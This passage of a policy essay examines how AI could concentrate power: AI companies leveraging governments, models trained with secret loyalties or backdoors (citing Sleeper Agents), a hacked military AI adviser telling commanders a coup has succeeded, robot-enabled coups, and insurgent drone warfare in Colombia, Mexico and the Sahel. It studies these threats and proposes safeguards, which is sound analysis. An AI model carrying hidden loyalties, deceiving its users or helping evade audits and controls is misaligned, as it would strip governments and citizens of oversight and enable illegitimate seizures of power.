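Musk could refuse particular Ukrainian requests about Starlink, and a complete shutdown would have been a disaster for the Ukrainian army, but he could not govern Ukraine by collecting taxes or appointing ministers. The American government had far more influence over SpaceX than Ukraine did, because SpaceX is an American company that relies on American launch licences and government contracts. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made the service depend less on Musk's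 wishes.

Daily Sabah's opinion column *Techno-oligarchy* goes further and likens SpaceX to the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India with its own army and tax collectors. But SpaceX has no army and taxes nobody. And while the East India Company conquered people who had no control over it, the British state that had chartered it kept legal authority over it. Parliament tightened its supervision of the company from the 1770s and took over the company's territories in 1858. So a company may be able to overpower foreign governments long before it can resist its own.

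An AI supplier could gain more influence than Starlink had, because AI could help an army choose targets or plan supplies, as well as carry out the kind of support role Starlink plays in communications. A supplier that cannot switch off the government's copy, as Anthropic could not with Claude, can still withhold new versions. This threat grows more serious the faster AI improves, so an intelligence explosion would make the government's dependence on its supplier much worse.

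How long it takes to change suppliers matters as much as whether another supplier exists. The Pentagon needed about half a year to move most of its classified work away from Claude. That delay was tolerable in a contract dispute, but in a three-week crisis the government would not have had time to switch. Officials could threaten the company's executives with prison, and most would probably comply. But staff can do poor work under compulsion, and the government might not be able to tell.

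### Secret loyalties

The government would at least know it had a problem if a company refused to supply it with AI. If the company instead supplied AI that was secretly loyal to someone else, the government would think the AI was a good tool until the AI turned on it. Cotra compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how such systems could spread through the economy, the government and the military while constantly looking for ways to help the people they really serve.

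Alex Kastner (2025) tells a story of how this could happen in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the story, the chief executive of the leading AI company arranges for its AI to be secretly loyal to him. The AI helps to build its successors, which inherit the loyalty, and the government comes to rely on them. By the time anyone could object, the systems that advise officials and run much of the military already obey him, so he never has to fight the army.

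Kastner lists four assumptions behind the story:

- Developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they want them to have.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals an AI system actually has, or nobody with the power to check does so.
- One company has a commanding lead.
- Its chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

Kastner admits that the assumptions about giving and checking goals conflict. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him either. He might trust the training process more than outsiders do because he knows what went into it, but he would still be risking everything on a system whose loyalty he couldn't confirm.

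Part of the mechanism already works in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. These models followed a simple trigger, whereas an AI with a useful secret loyalty would have to judge for itself when to act and when to keep quiet, even in situations nobody had planned for. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be hardest to detect when a company's technology is well ahead of its overseers' technology.

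The government could make the plan much harder by buying from several companies. If models from different companies checked one another's work, a loyal model would have to fool the others or persuade them to join in. It would also have to stay loyal through any further training by the government. The commanding lead matters in Kastner's story because it leaves the government with no other company's AI to check the leader's.

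Another obstacle is that the employees who prepare the training data and run the training job could tell the authorities. As AI does more of the research, fewer people see each step. METR was told that Anthropic's research still advances mainly through people working with AI, rather than AI working alone. If that changes, a chief executive might need only one or two helpers, or none. An honest AI system might refuse to help, but a developer can also train a version that never refuses.

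A company needs far less power to sell the military AI that is secretly loyal to the company than to build weapons in secret. It does not have to outspend or outfight the military, because the military pays for the AI that takes it over. But this takes time, since governments adopt technology slowly, and it works only if they give AI systems real control, because a system that only drafts emails for generals could mislead them but could not command their troops.

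### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the LessWrong forum user nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes led by AI company leaders account for about 8%, and most of the total involves a head of government.

Both figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. They also assume that AI systems will reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Readers who doubt either assumption would lower the figures. For example, someone who thinks there is an even chance that both hold would put the chance of a company leader taking control in this way at about 4%.

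The company figure is lower, nonplus explains, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing strength and step in. A reader named Linch made a related objection under Cotra's essay, arguing that the government is much more likely to take over the AI companies, wholly or in part, than to lose to one. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could openly build up its strength and win, but a weaker reason to dismiss secret loyalties, because the government wouldn't notice them until it was too late to intervene.

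These percentages are judgements. The share of coups that succeed can be measured from past attempts, but no company has ever had superintelligent AI, so there are no cases to count. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model, which itself relies on more detailed gut estimates.

Such models can be very sensitive to their inputs. Suppose a takeover requires five things to happen, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all five is about 8%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%, and if each has a 70% chance, it is about 17%, more than five times as high. Nobody can say whether one such input, the chance that officials would miss a secret loyalty, is 50% or 70%.

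Kastner's colleagues gave estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that people keep control of AI.

The ranking nonplus gives the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages. A head of government already commands the army and the police, whereas a company leader would have to deceive them, take them over or defeat them.

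## How armed force without soldiers could be captured from inside the state

A president who wants to rule without limits already commands the army, but still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to obey, and in the longer run the taxpayers who fund them all. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in a 1741 essay that the ruled are always stronger than their rulers, so only opinion keeps a government in power. Even a tyrant like the sultan of Egypt, he wrote, might treat his subjects like animals but had to win over his own guards.

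Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that AI could free governments from depending on their people's cooperation. Until now, governments have needed soldiers, police and officials to maintain their monopoly on legitimate force, and taxes on people's work to pay for it. This need for cooperation gave people bargaining power. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, a government might no longer need to bargain with its people. Ball thinks this could happen even if elections carried on as usual.

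Ball quotes Hume with the word "popular" added before "opinion", which slightly changes Hume's point. Hume's sultan could do without popular support as long as his guards stayed loyal, as many modern dictators have. Taxpayers can put pressure on a ruler over years, but in the first hours of a coup it matters more whether the people with guns obey. A ruler with armed robots would not have to worry about soldiers disobeying.

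AI could strengthen the state's monopoly on violence while leaving fewer people in charge of it. Robot police might drive out the gangs that govern parts of many cities. A country's score for its monopoly on force would then rise, even if only a dozen people controlled the robots.

But human soldiers can also overthrow the government. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. Machines that obeyed only the elected government would protect it from its own generals. In a country where generals often seize power, that protection might justify giving up soldiers who can refuse orders. Generals almost never seize power in an established democracy, where the greater danger is an elected leader whose orders the armed forces cannot refuse.

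### Seoul, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. He sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which can vote to end martial law. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, he told the special forces commander and others to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. At 01:02 the next morning, the lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. In February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). He has appealed.

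Many officials obstructed Yoon. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang three times refused the special forces' helicopters permission to cross Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived 40 minutes late, at 23:40. One army corps sent no troops after its legal director called the order illegal. The police chief sealed off the Assembly but did not arrest lawmakers, and the deputy head of the intelligence service did not act on an order Yoon gave him by telephone.

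Some of the most celebrated refusals are less clear. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, said three days later that he had defied a "clearly illegal" order to drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But Asia Business Daily's *Gwak Jong-geun* (another spelling of his name) reports that prosecutors accused him of passing the order on. His subordinates testified that he did, according to the same newspaper's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Kwak told lawmakers that he had discussed firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity, and that his field commanders said no (*Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*).

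Won also praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge from the Assembly. In August 2026 prosecutors indicted Cho for taking part in the insurrection. They say he had sent soldiers towards the Assembly with batons, and did not immediately withdraw them when he received the order to remove lawmakers. An earlier special prosecutor had not charged Cho, judging that his response was passive or amounted to a refusal. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports Cho's defence that he took the operation for a surprise drill and deliberately held his men back.

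It is safer to say the coup failed because soldiers were slow than because they all refused orders. After the helicopters landed, the troops had 82 minutes to clear the building before the vote, and they did not. The Constitutional Court credited both citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

This kind of delay would be hard to build into a machine. Colonel Kim did not have to work out whether martial law was constitutional, because an unanswered question was enough reason to delay the helicopters. Kwak said that troops who dragged lawmakers out would have faced legal responsibility later, but a robot cannot be sent to prison. Buyers are also unlikely to want a robot that delays whenever an order seems unusual.

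### Three ways to do without consent

Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup possible without many people's cooperation. In all three, it assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

The simplest route is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Designers have to tell a military robot whose orders to follow, and the president usually has a good legal claim to come first. Laws, orders and ethical norms sometimes conflict, and it is hard to specify in advance which should take priority. Militaries now deal with this by building AI systems that follow instructions and making human operators responsible for obeying the law. If the operators are removed and nothing replaces their judgement, the robots will follow illegal instructions too.

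AI that is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive could let that executive take over a government that bought it. Secret loyalties are less useful to a president, who may be able to demand loyalty openly. They are more useful to people outside the chain of command, such as a foreign spy or a senior engineer. Careful checks on the finished weapons might still miss a loyalty inherited from the AI systems that designed them.

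The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president shares the best hacking AI with only a few senior officials, then uses it to break into the army's robots, disabling some and imposing martial law with the rest. In another, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military consults and use it to tell all its users at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

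The second scenario needs no robots, so it is more plausible in the near term. Coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, since an officer who believes that everyone else has joined has little reason to resist alone. In Seoul, Kwak's field commanders could tell him directly that they would not go further. If they had relied on a single AI system to learn what other units were doing, whoever controlled it could have used it to tell each commander that the others had already agreed to continue.

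*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies building the most advanced AI appeared to have no rules on who inside them may use it, or for what. It recommended limiting access according to need and setting up a board to oversee that access. Putting all advanced AI development in one government project would raise the same problem, with officials as the insiders. Forethought accepts that such a project could reduce racing between companies and make the AI harder to steal, but warns that it would leave no independent developer able to check the project's work.

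### A coup from procurement to seizure

One of Forethought's examples starts with a military buying robots during a crisis and ends when those robots will follow illegal orders from the head of state. The last two rows of the table continue from there with events similar to what Yoon attempted.

| Stage | What happens | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Tension with a rival country leads the military to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers | Legislators who vote on the money, and procurement officers |
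| Rules | The president insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, without saying which comes first | Military lawyers and the supplier's engineers |
| Testing | Fear of war cuts the tests short, and nobody tries giving the robots an illegal order from the president | Testers who have to approve the system |
| Replacement | Robots take over from the human units around the capital | Officers who lose their commands and could warn the public |
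| Order | The president declares an emergency and sends the robots to close the legislature | Nobody in the units that carry out the order |
| Aftermath | The president dissolves the legislature and rules by decree | Remaining soldiers, officials, judges and strikers |

A person could have stopped this coup by refusing at any of the first four stages, but every step has an innocent explanation. A lawyer who objected to the rules would be worrying about something a popular president might never do, while colleagues worried about an actual war. The officers in Seoul had much less time but a much easier judgement, because they could see that there was no war and that their orders were to remove lawmakers.

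Resistance after a coup is possible but harder. The plotters do not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A general who still had human troops would have to decide whether to send them against robots.

### How far armies are from fighting without people

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority of these missions delivered supplies. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports that in one brigade with a battalion of ground robots, combat makes up only 2% of the robots' tasks. If that share held across the army, which it may not, about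 630 of October's missions would have been combat.

A few of those missions look like war without soldiers. In July, an uncrewed boat put a ground robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot attacked targets using a machine gun with AI-assisted aiming. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger attack, which Russian drones stopped.

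No soldiers accompanied these robots, but people generally operate them from further back. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes a command centre where operators sit at screens holding controllers. Their corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. But robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan (2026) calls this the first generation of robotic ground combat, in which robots work in teams with people and ordinary weapons.

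Yoon needed troops who could clear a building, so robots like these could not have carried out his order. They might have kept lawmakers out, which would have served him just as well if too few had reached the chamber to vote. On this evidence, no army could yet hold a capital without people, and an army that relies on remote operators still needs those operators to follow orders, which they can refuse to do.

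A force of remotely operated robots would still depend on people, but perhaps on far fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and 1% of a 5,000-strong garrison would follow any order. The plotters have only 50 reliable people. If each of them could operate 20 robots, and each robot could do a soldier's job, those 50 would be enough. Working remotely, they also wouldn't have to face the crowd. The danger could therefore arrive well before full autonomy.

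Military caution will probably delay armies that can fight without people, perhaps by years, but a long war could end that delay quickly. Commanders do not want weapons that might attack their own side. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Forethought expects militaries to become less cautious as they compete, and Ukraine turned to ground robots quickly once drones had made the roads to the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, though wanting the option does not mean that it plans to use it.

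### Safeguards and who could disable them

Most of Forethought's proposals try to put back some version of the human refusal that automation removes.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | A clear rule for when orders and law conflict, and testing by several independent groups | The supplier, or a president who makes the supplier retrain it |
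| Several officers must approve large operations | Officers who do not owe their jobs to one person | A president who can replace them |
| No autonomous weapons against citizens at home | Enough human soldiers to deal with an insurrection | A government that changes the rule in an emergency |
| Several suppliers using different AI | At least two developers with comparable models | The defence ministry, or a developer that pulls far ahead |
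| Audits for secret loyalties | Access to the model, its training data and its code | A company that withholds access, or a government that classifies the material |
| An off-switch outside the AI itself | A reliable link to every robot and a trustworthy person to hold the switch | The holder, the manufacturer or a good hacker |
| Wide access to the best AI | Sharing it with legislators, auditors and company staff | Executives or officials who restrict it on security grounds |

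The most obvious remedy is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, but somebody has to decide which orders are illegal. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that Yoon still maintains his decree was a lawful use of his powers. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it was not. A robot outside a parliament would have minutes to decide, and the president might have used another AI to write a persuasive legal case for the order. If the designers made the robot more likely to refuse, an enemy could try to paralyse it in wartime by feeding it false evidence that its orders were illegal.

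Simple rules about place and procedure avoid much of this difficulty. A rule could keep armed robots out of the capital unless several named people, including some outside the executive, agreed to let them in. The robots would only have to wait for an answer, as Colonel Kim did, and would not have to judge the order. Delay can be deadly at the front, but a 40-minute wait outside a parliament will rarely do much harm. The rule has to cover blocking doors as well as shooting, because a coup may succeed without gunfire.

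Using several suppliers is commonly proposed as a way to limit concentrated power, and it helps against secret loyalties but not open ones. If the military tells five companies to build robots that put the president's orders first, all five will build robots that do so. Even a secret loyalty could reach every robot if the companies all rely on the same AI model to design their products.

Rival agencies help prevent capture only if they can make their own decisions. In Seoul, the helicopters needed permission, and an officer refused it. If copies of one AI system with the same instructions had handled both the request and the decision, the system would have granted permission automatically.

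Forethought argues that contracts are a promising safeguard because governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service on their own. But the Pentagon did not need to change Anthropic's terms, because it could move the work to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Audits may fail when the company's AI is more advanced than the auditors', and even a good audit covers the model only as it was that day. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model and keeping copies in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model.

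Personal responsibility may be a better safeguard than some of the technical measures. Kwak expected the courts to hold troops to account, which they could do only if investigators could find out who had done what. Ball wants people to be able to trace any high-stakes action by an AI system to a responsible person or organisation. For military robots, this would require a log that the commander-in-chief cannot erase. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the court upheld findings that Yoon falsified the martial law proclamation and later destroyed it. At least one copy of the log would therefore have to be kept out of the president's reach.

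A determined president with enough support could remove most of these safeguards, as Forethought acknowledges. It argues that they would still prevent some coups, because many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This seems right, but some removals are much easier to notice than others. Sacking a dozen generals would make the news, while an overnight change to a robot's training might not. A safeguard therefore gives more warning the more it depends on people whom the president would have to dismiss in public.

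### Losing the check without a coup

People could also lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on Tilly's point that rulers made concessions to people whose taxes and military service they needed. A country that wants to compete also has to educate its people, and educated people tend to demand a say in government. The paper suggests that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

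Governments have good reasons to replace soldiers and officials with AI one job at a time. A country that keeps human soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI officials would work all night, cost less and take no bribes. They also wouldn't build power bases of their own, as human officials sometimes do, which would appeal to any ruler who worries about disloyalty.

Life might well improve at first, with less crime and better public services. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean. Review boards might need AI to understand what other AI systems had done. Once most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by ignoring its voters, and protesters could put little pressure on it by withholding their work or taxes.

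The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue and need less from their people. Such states are often less responsive to their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one after becoming very rich from it, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. The risk could also be greater with armed force that needs no soldiers, because even the richest oil state still needs people to staff its police and army.

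The safeguards against coups would do little here, because each replacement could be legal and even popular, so a robot would have no illegal order to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Some measures are obvious, such as reserving certain posts in the police and the courts for humans, but they cost money every year and protect against a danger that may never be visible.

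Ball wants to balance power so that no person or small group can dominate the rest, as the American founders tried to do. He does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because power would also be unbalanced if any individual could easily harm millions of people. He has not yet proposed institutions that would achieve this balance, and he calls his team's work a beginning.

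## Insurgents and cartels with cheap drones

Robots could free a ruler from needing soldiers, who can refuse orders, but when robots are cheap enough for an army to buy in bulk, its enemies can often afford them too. Guerrillas in Colombia, drug cartels in Mexico, and jihadists and separatists in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, now attack with small drones adapted from civilian models. These groups are fighting over particular valleys, roads and towns, and their drone attacks have so far needed very little AI.

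### How a drone helps a group hold ground

To control a valley, an armed group has to know who is moving through it and make the state's forces reluctant to stay. Drones help with both. According to an October 2026 analysis by Fundación Ideas para la Paz (FIP), a Colombian research foundation, armed groups use drones to check that their camps are safe, follow patrols, watch villages, and find illegal mines and coca fields. Infobae's *Cada 20 horas se registra un ataque con drones* (2026) reports that they also use drones to support extortion. They can attack a police station from a few kilometres away, so its defenders have nobody to shoot back at.

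FIP adds that a drone pilot is quicker to train than a fighter and that the groups now run their own pilot schools. Semana's *La FIP revela que el 95% de los atentados con drones kamikaze* (2026) quotes a message in which the guerrilla commander known as Iván Mordisco estimated that a drone costing 6 million pesos, roughly $1,600, could destroy a helicopter. The defender's costs are higher still because it has to protect every base, vehicle and fuel tank from an attacker who needs to find only one exposed target.

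Armed groups can use drones without planning to take over the country. The United Nations Mine Action Service concludes in *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026) that Colombian groups mainly want to control the corridors they use for drug trafficking and illegal mining.

### Colombia since 2023

FIP dates Colombia's first drone attack with explosives to July 2023, although UNMAS notes that troops had stopped two armed drones in 2019. FIP counts 119 attacks on the security forces in 2024, 277 in 2025 and 318 between 1 January and 1 October 2026, about one every 20 hours. The official count for 2026 had reached 390 by 19 November, according to El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026).

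FIP attributes 95% of the attacks since 2023 to two organisations. The Estado Mayor Central (EMC), Mordisco's faction of former FARC guerrillas who rejected the 2016 peace agreement, accounts for 72%. The National Liberation Army (ELN), an older guerrilla group, accounts for 23%, but it is catching up. It carried out 36 attacks in 2025 and 132 in the first nine months of 2026.

From 2024 to early October 2026, drone attacks killed 25 members of the security forces and wounded 401. They also killed 6 civilians and wounded 55. That is about one death for every 23 attacks. On 7 November, an attack on a base at Santa Rosa killed three soldiers and wounded 47. The authorities blame the ELN for the attack, in which improvised mortars were used as well as drones. In mid-November, Defence Minister Jorge Mora gave higher totals of 42 soldiers dead and 545 wounded, and the Santa Rosa attack explains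 only part of the difference. On 30 November, drones killed three more soldiers at another base in the same region.

Deaths are a poor measure of what the attacks achieve, because a garrison under bombardment is not patrolling. Veja's *Como guerrilhas colombianas incorporam táticas da guerra na Ucrânia* (2026) describes drones surrounding the town of El Tambo and dropping more than twenty explosives on its police base in one hour. An EMC document that the army captured calls drones the best way to fight the state and recommends them for every unit.

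These groups have also grown stronger for reasons other than drones. Veja reports that they gained territory, recruits and income while the previous president, Gustavo Petro, was negotiating with them and military pressure was low. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 and ordered new offensives. August was also the month with the most drone attacks, so some of this year's increase may reflect more fighting.

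### Why the counts differ

Three organisations have published yearly totals for Colombia, and they disagree by a factor of two or more.

| Source | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIP | Attacks in the security forces' records | 2 | 119 | 277 |
| Defence ministry | "Effective" attacks on the security forces | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| ACLED | Attacks on anyone, from press and local reports | 1 | 38 | 149 |

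The figures from ACLED, which monitors armed conflicts worldwide, are probably lower than the ministry's because many attacks on remote outposts go unreported. Both sets of figures appear in The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

The gap between FIP and the ministry is harder to explain. UNMAS gives 119 officially reported incidents for 2024, the same as FIP, so the ministry's 61 could be the ones that did damage. But in 2025 the ministry counted more effective attacks than FIP counted attacks of any kind, so its count can't be a subset of FIP's. The ministry may have changed what it calls effective, or the two may have used different versions of the records. Either way, the ministry's increase of 445% between 2024 and 2025 is probably too high. FIP's total grew by a factor of 2.3 and ACLED's by a factor of 3.9, so it is safe to say that attacks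 at least doubled.

UNMAS attributes a rise in military casualties, from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025, to drones. But the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so those figures must include casualties from other causes.

### What jamming stops

Most drones in these conflicts depend on a radio link to a pilot, and jammers drown out that link. The defence ministry says it detected about 9,000 attempted attacks in 2025 and jammed around 96% of them. That leaves about 360, close to the 333 effective attacks the ministry reported. But the match may not be an independent check, since officials could have calculated the 96% from the 333. They also cannot count attempts they failed to detect.

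If the figures are roughly right, the groups made about 27 attempts for each effective attack. Even if they lost a $1,600 drone in every attempt, an effective attack would cost around $43,000, far less than the price of a helicopter.

The 96% success rate could also drop sharply, because some groups now use drones that receive the pilot's signal through a long optical fibre, which leaves no radio link to jam. Veja reports at least three such attacks in Colombia. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the 9,000 attempts had used fibre, all 900 would have escaped the jammers, along with 4% of the other 8,100. That total of 1,224 is more than triple the number that would have got through without fibre.

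Petro's government planned to protect the security forces with a National Anti-Drone Shield of radars, detectors and jammers, costing 6.2 trillion pesos (about $1.7 billion). Mora says he found no contracts, no secure funding and no workable design when he took over, according to Infobae's *Ministerio de Defensa afirmó que el Escudo Nacional Antidrones era un proyecto* (2026). His ministry closed the project on 14 August. He also blames a circular of 31 March that stopped units from buying their own jammers while they waited for the shield.

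His predecessor, Pedro Sánchez, replies in Infobae's *Cruce de mensajes entre los ministros de Defensa* (2026) that technical committees of serving soldiers and police studied the market for seven months and found nothing that met the country's needs. That may be a good reason not to sign a contract for the whole shield, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid a battalion from buying a jammer that works against most of the drones it faces.

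Mora's own plan is too slow to keep most units supplied with up-to-date equipment. In Blu Radio's *Gobierno anterior prohibió la compra de inhibidores*, he says the army can make 40 anti-drone systems a week for 3,500 platoons and 2,200 police stations. Giving one to each would take nearly three years, but he also says such equipment is obsolete within three to six months. At that rate the army would never have more than about 520 to 1,040 up-to-date systems, enough for 9% to 18% of those units. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models favour the defender at large scale only if it can cover every point, and Colombia is far from doing so.

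### Mexico and the Sahel

Researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha counted 221 armed drone incidents by Mexican cartels and other criminal groups between 2021 and 2025, 27 of which killed a total of 77 people, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). That is about one death for every three incidents, a far higher rate than in Colombia. Differences in reporting and targets, rather than in the drones themselves, probably explain most of the gap. The Mexican count relies on public information, which tends to miss attacks that hurt nobody, and the cartels mostly attack civilians, village defence forces and rival gangs, who have less protection than an army.

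Attacks on Mexican police and soldiers are rarer but seem to be increasing. For now, drones mainly help cartels fight over places that the state already controls poorly. Håvard Haugstvedt, whose study of 44 cartel attacks features in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026), likens the attacks to miniature strategic bombing campaigns meant to force people to comply.

In the Sahel, armed groups are fighting national armies for control of whole towns. The most active, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, dropped two bombs from a drone on a rival militia in Mali in September 2023, but neither exploded. It made 81 drone attacks in 2025 and another 96 by October 2026, according to ACLED figures reported by Reuters and cited in Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement,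 have made a combined 235 drone attacks since 2023.

The armies have hardly any defence against drones. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, examined 245 drone incidents in the Sahel, including some by other groups, and found that anti-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten.

On 25 April 2026, JNIM and the FLA attacked across Mali, killed the defence minister and took the northern city of Kidal. Drones helped, but the FLA's own footage from Kidal shows only four drone strikes, so fighters on the ground carried out most of the attack. Lyammouri and Milnes found a similar result when they simulated attacks that combine drones with infantry. Giving soldiers portable anti-drone equipment raised the share of drones they stopped from 10% to 29%, but casualties barely fell because the infantry still completed the attack.

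Mali's army re-entered Kidal on 6 October without a fight. AP's *Mali Says Its Forces Have Retaken the Northern Rebel Stronghold of Kidal* (2026) reports that the FLA said it had left partly because of the "disproportionate" use of air power by Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports Mali's military government. Air strikes by the government and its allies had risen from just under 7 a week to nearly 16 since April. Some of them used Russian Lancet attack drones, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : la Russie déploie des drones kamikazes Lancet contre les rebelles* (2026). At that pace, the government and its allies carry out as many strikes in fifteen weeks as JNIM and the FLA carried out with drones in three years.

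So the state could use the new weapons too, and it had more of them. But the strikes kill more than 60 people a week, up from fewer than 25. The American research group behind these numbers expects civilian deaths to bring the jihadists new recruits. Beverly Ochieng, an analyst at the consultancy Control Risks, calls the recapture largely "symbolic" in AFP and Reuters' *Mali's Army Says it Has Taken Kidal from Tuareg Rebels* (2026).

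Lyammouri and Milnes think that the groups' main weakness is supply. The groups have tried almost every advanced tactic but can't repeat any of them often, because they have no arms industry or state to supply them. Ukraine, by comparison, made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. The FLA may have some outside support. Its spokesman says Ukrainians trained its members on a 30-day course in 2023, and CNN reported in September that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with it in Mali, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). Ukraine denies supporting armed groups in the region.

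### What AI would add

These three cases depend almost entirely on cheap hardware and human pilots. A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by using a cable, but a person still flies it. AI could overcome jamming without a cable. Onboard software would recognise the target in the camera's picture and steer the last stretch alone, even if a jammer had cut the link to the pilot.

AI would also reduce the need for pilots, which may matter more. On 11 March 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones at an army camp beside the airport at Gao. It took 18 pilots to fly them, although people called the attack a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate from Ukrainian training data that the attack took about 8,600 hours of practice, or nearly 480 hours per pilot, and about 180 training drones. An attack like this is plainly slow to learn, even if dropping a bomb from a drone may be quick. Russian air defences reportedly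 shot down about half of the drones, and satellite pictures showed no major damage. If the drones had steered themselves, one or two people might have launched all 25, and the FLA could have used its training drones in the attack.

No researcher appears to have confirmed that an armed group in Colombia, Mexico or the Sahel has used a drone that chose or followed its target by itself. UNMAS describes the Colombian drones as mainly remotely operated. The UN's *Ataques con Sistemas Aéreos No Tripulados (UAS) con Artefactos Explosivos en Colombia* (2026) records what it calls a swarm attack near Jamundí in April, in which at least 15 drones wounded two soldiers. Its definition of a swarm requires linked drones under a single command centre, but it reports only that these drones flew at the same time.

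The most common claim about AI concerns JNIM. Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) write in the summary of *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* that commercial drones, consumer tools and "offline artificial intelligence" are now enough for increasingly lethal attacks. The paper's evidence is weaker than that claim. They say only that AI tools "may be supporting" the group, and they infer this from JNIM's ability to modify drones and from how people have used such tools in other wars. Even if they are right, a chatbot would be helping a technician, and the drone itself would be no smarter. A year later, Milnes and Lyammouri found that JNIM had shown no new capability for more than twelve months.

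AI guidance could still be in use without anyone noticing. In April 2026, two drones reached an army position near Aguelhok in Mali despite reported jamming. Lyammouri and Milnes thought the drones probably used optical fibre or another way around the jamming, and a soldier on the ground could not easily tell which. They also mention FLA pilots adjusting a "lock" on people running for cover, which might mean an automatic tracking aid, although they credit the pilots' skill.

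### Do drones weaken fragile states and harden strong ones?

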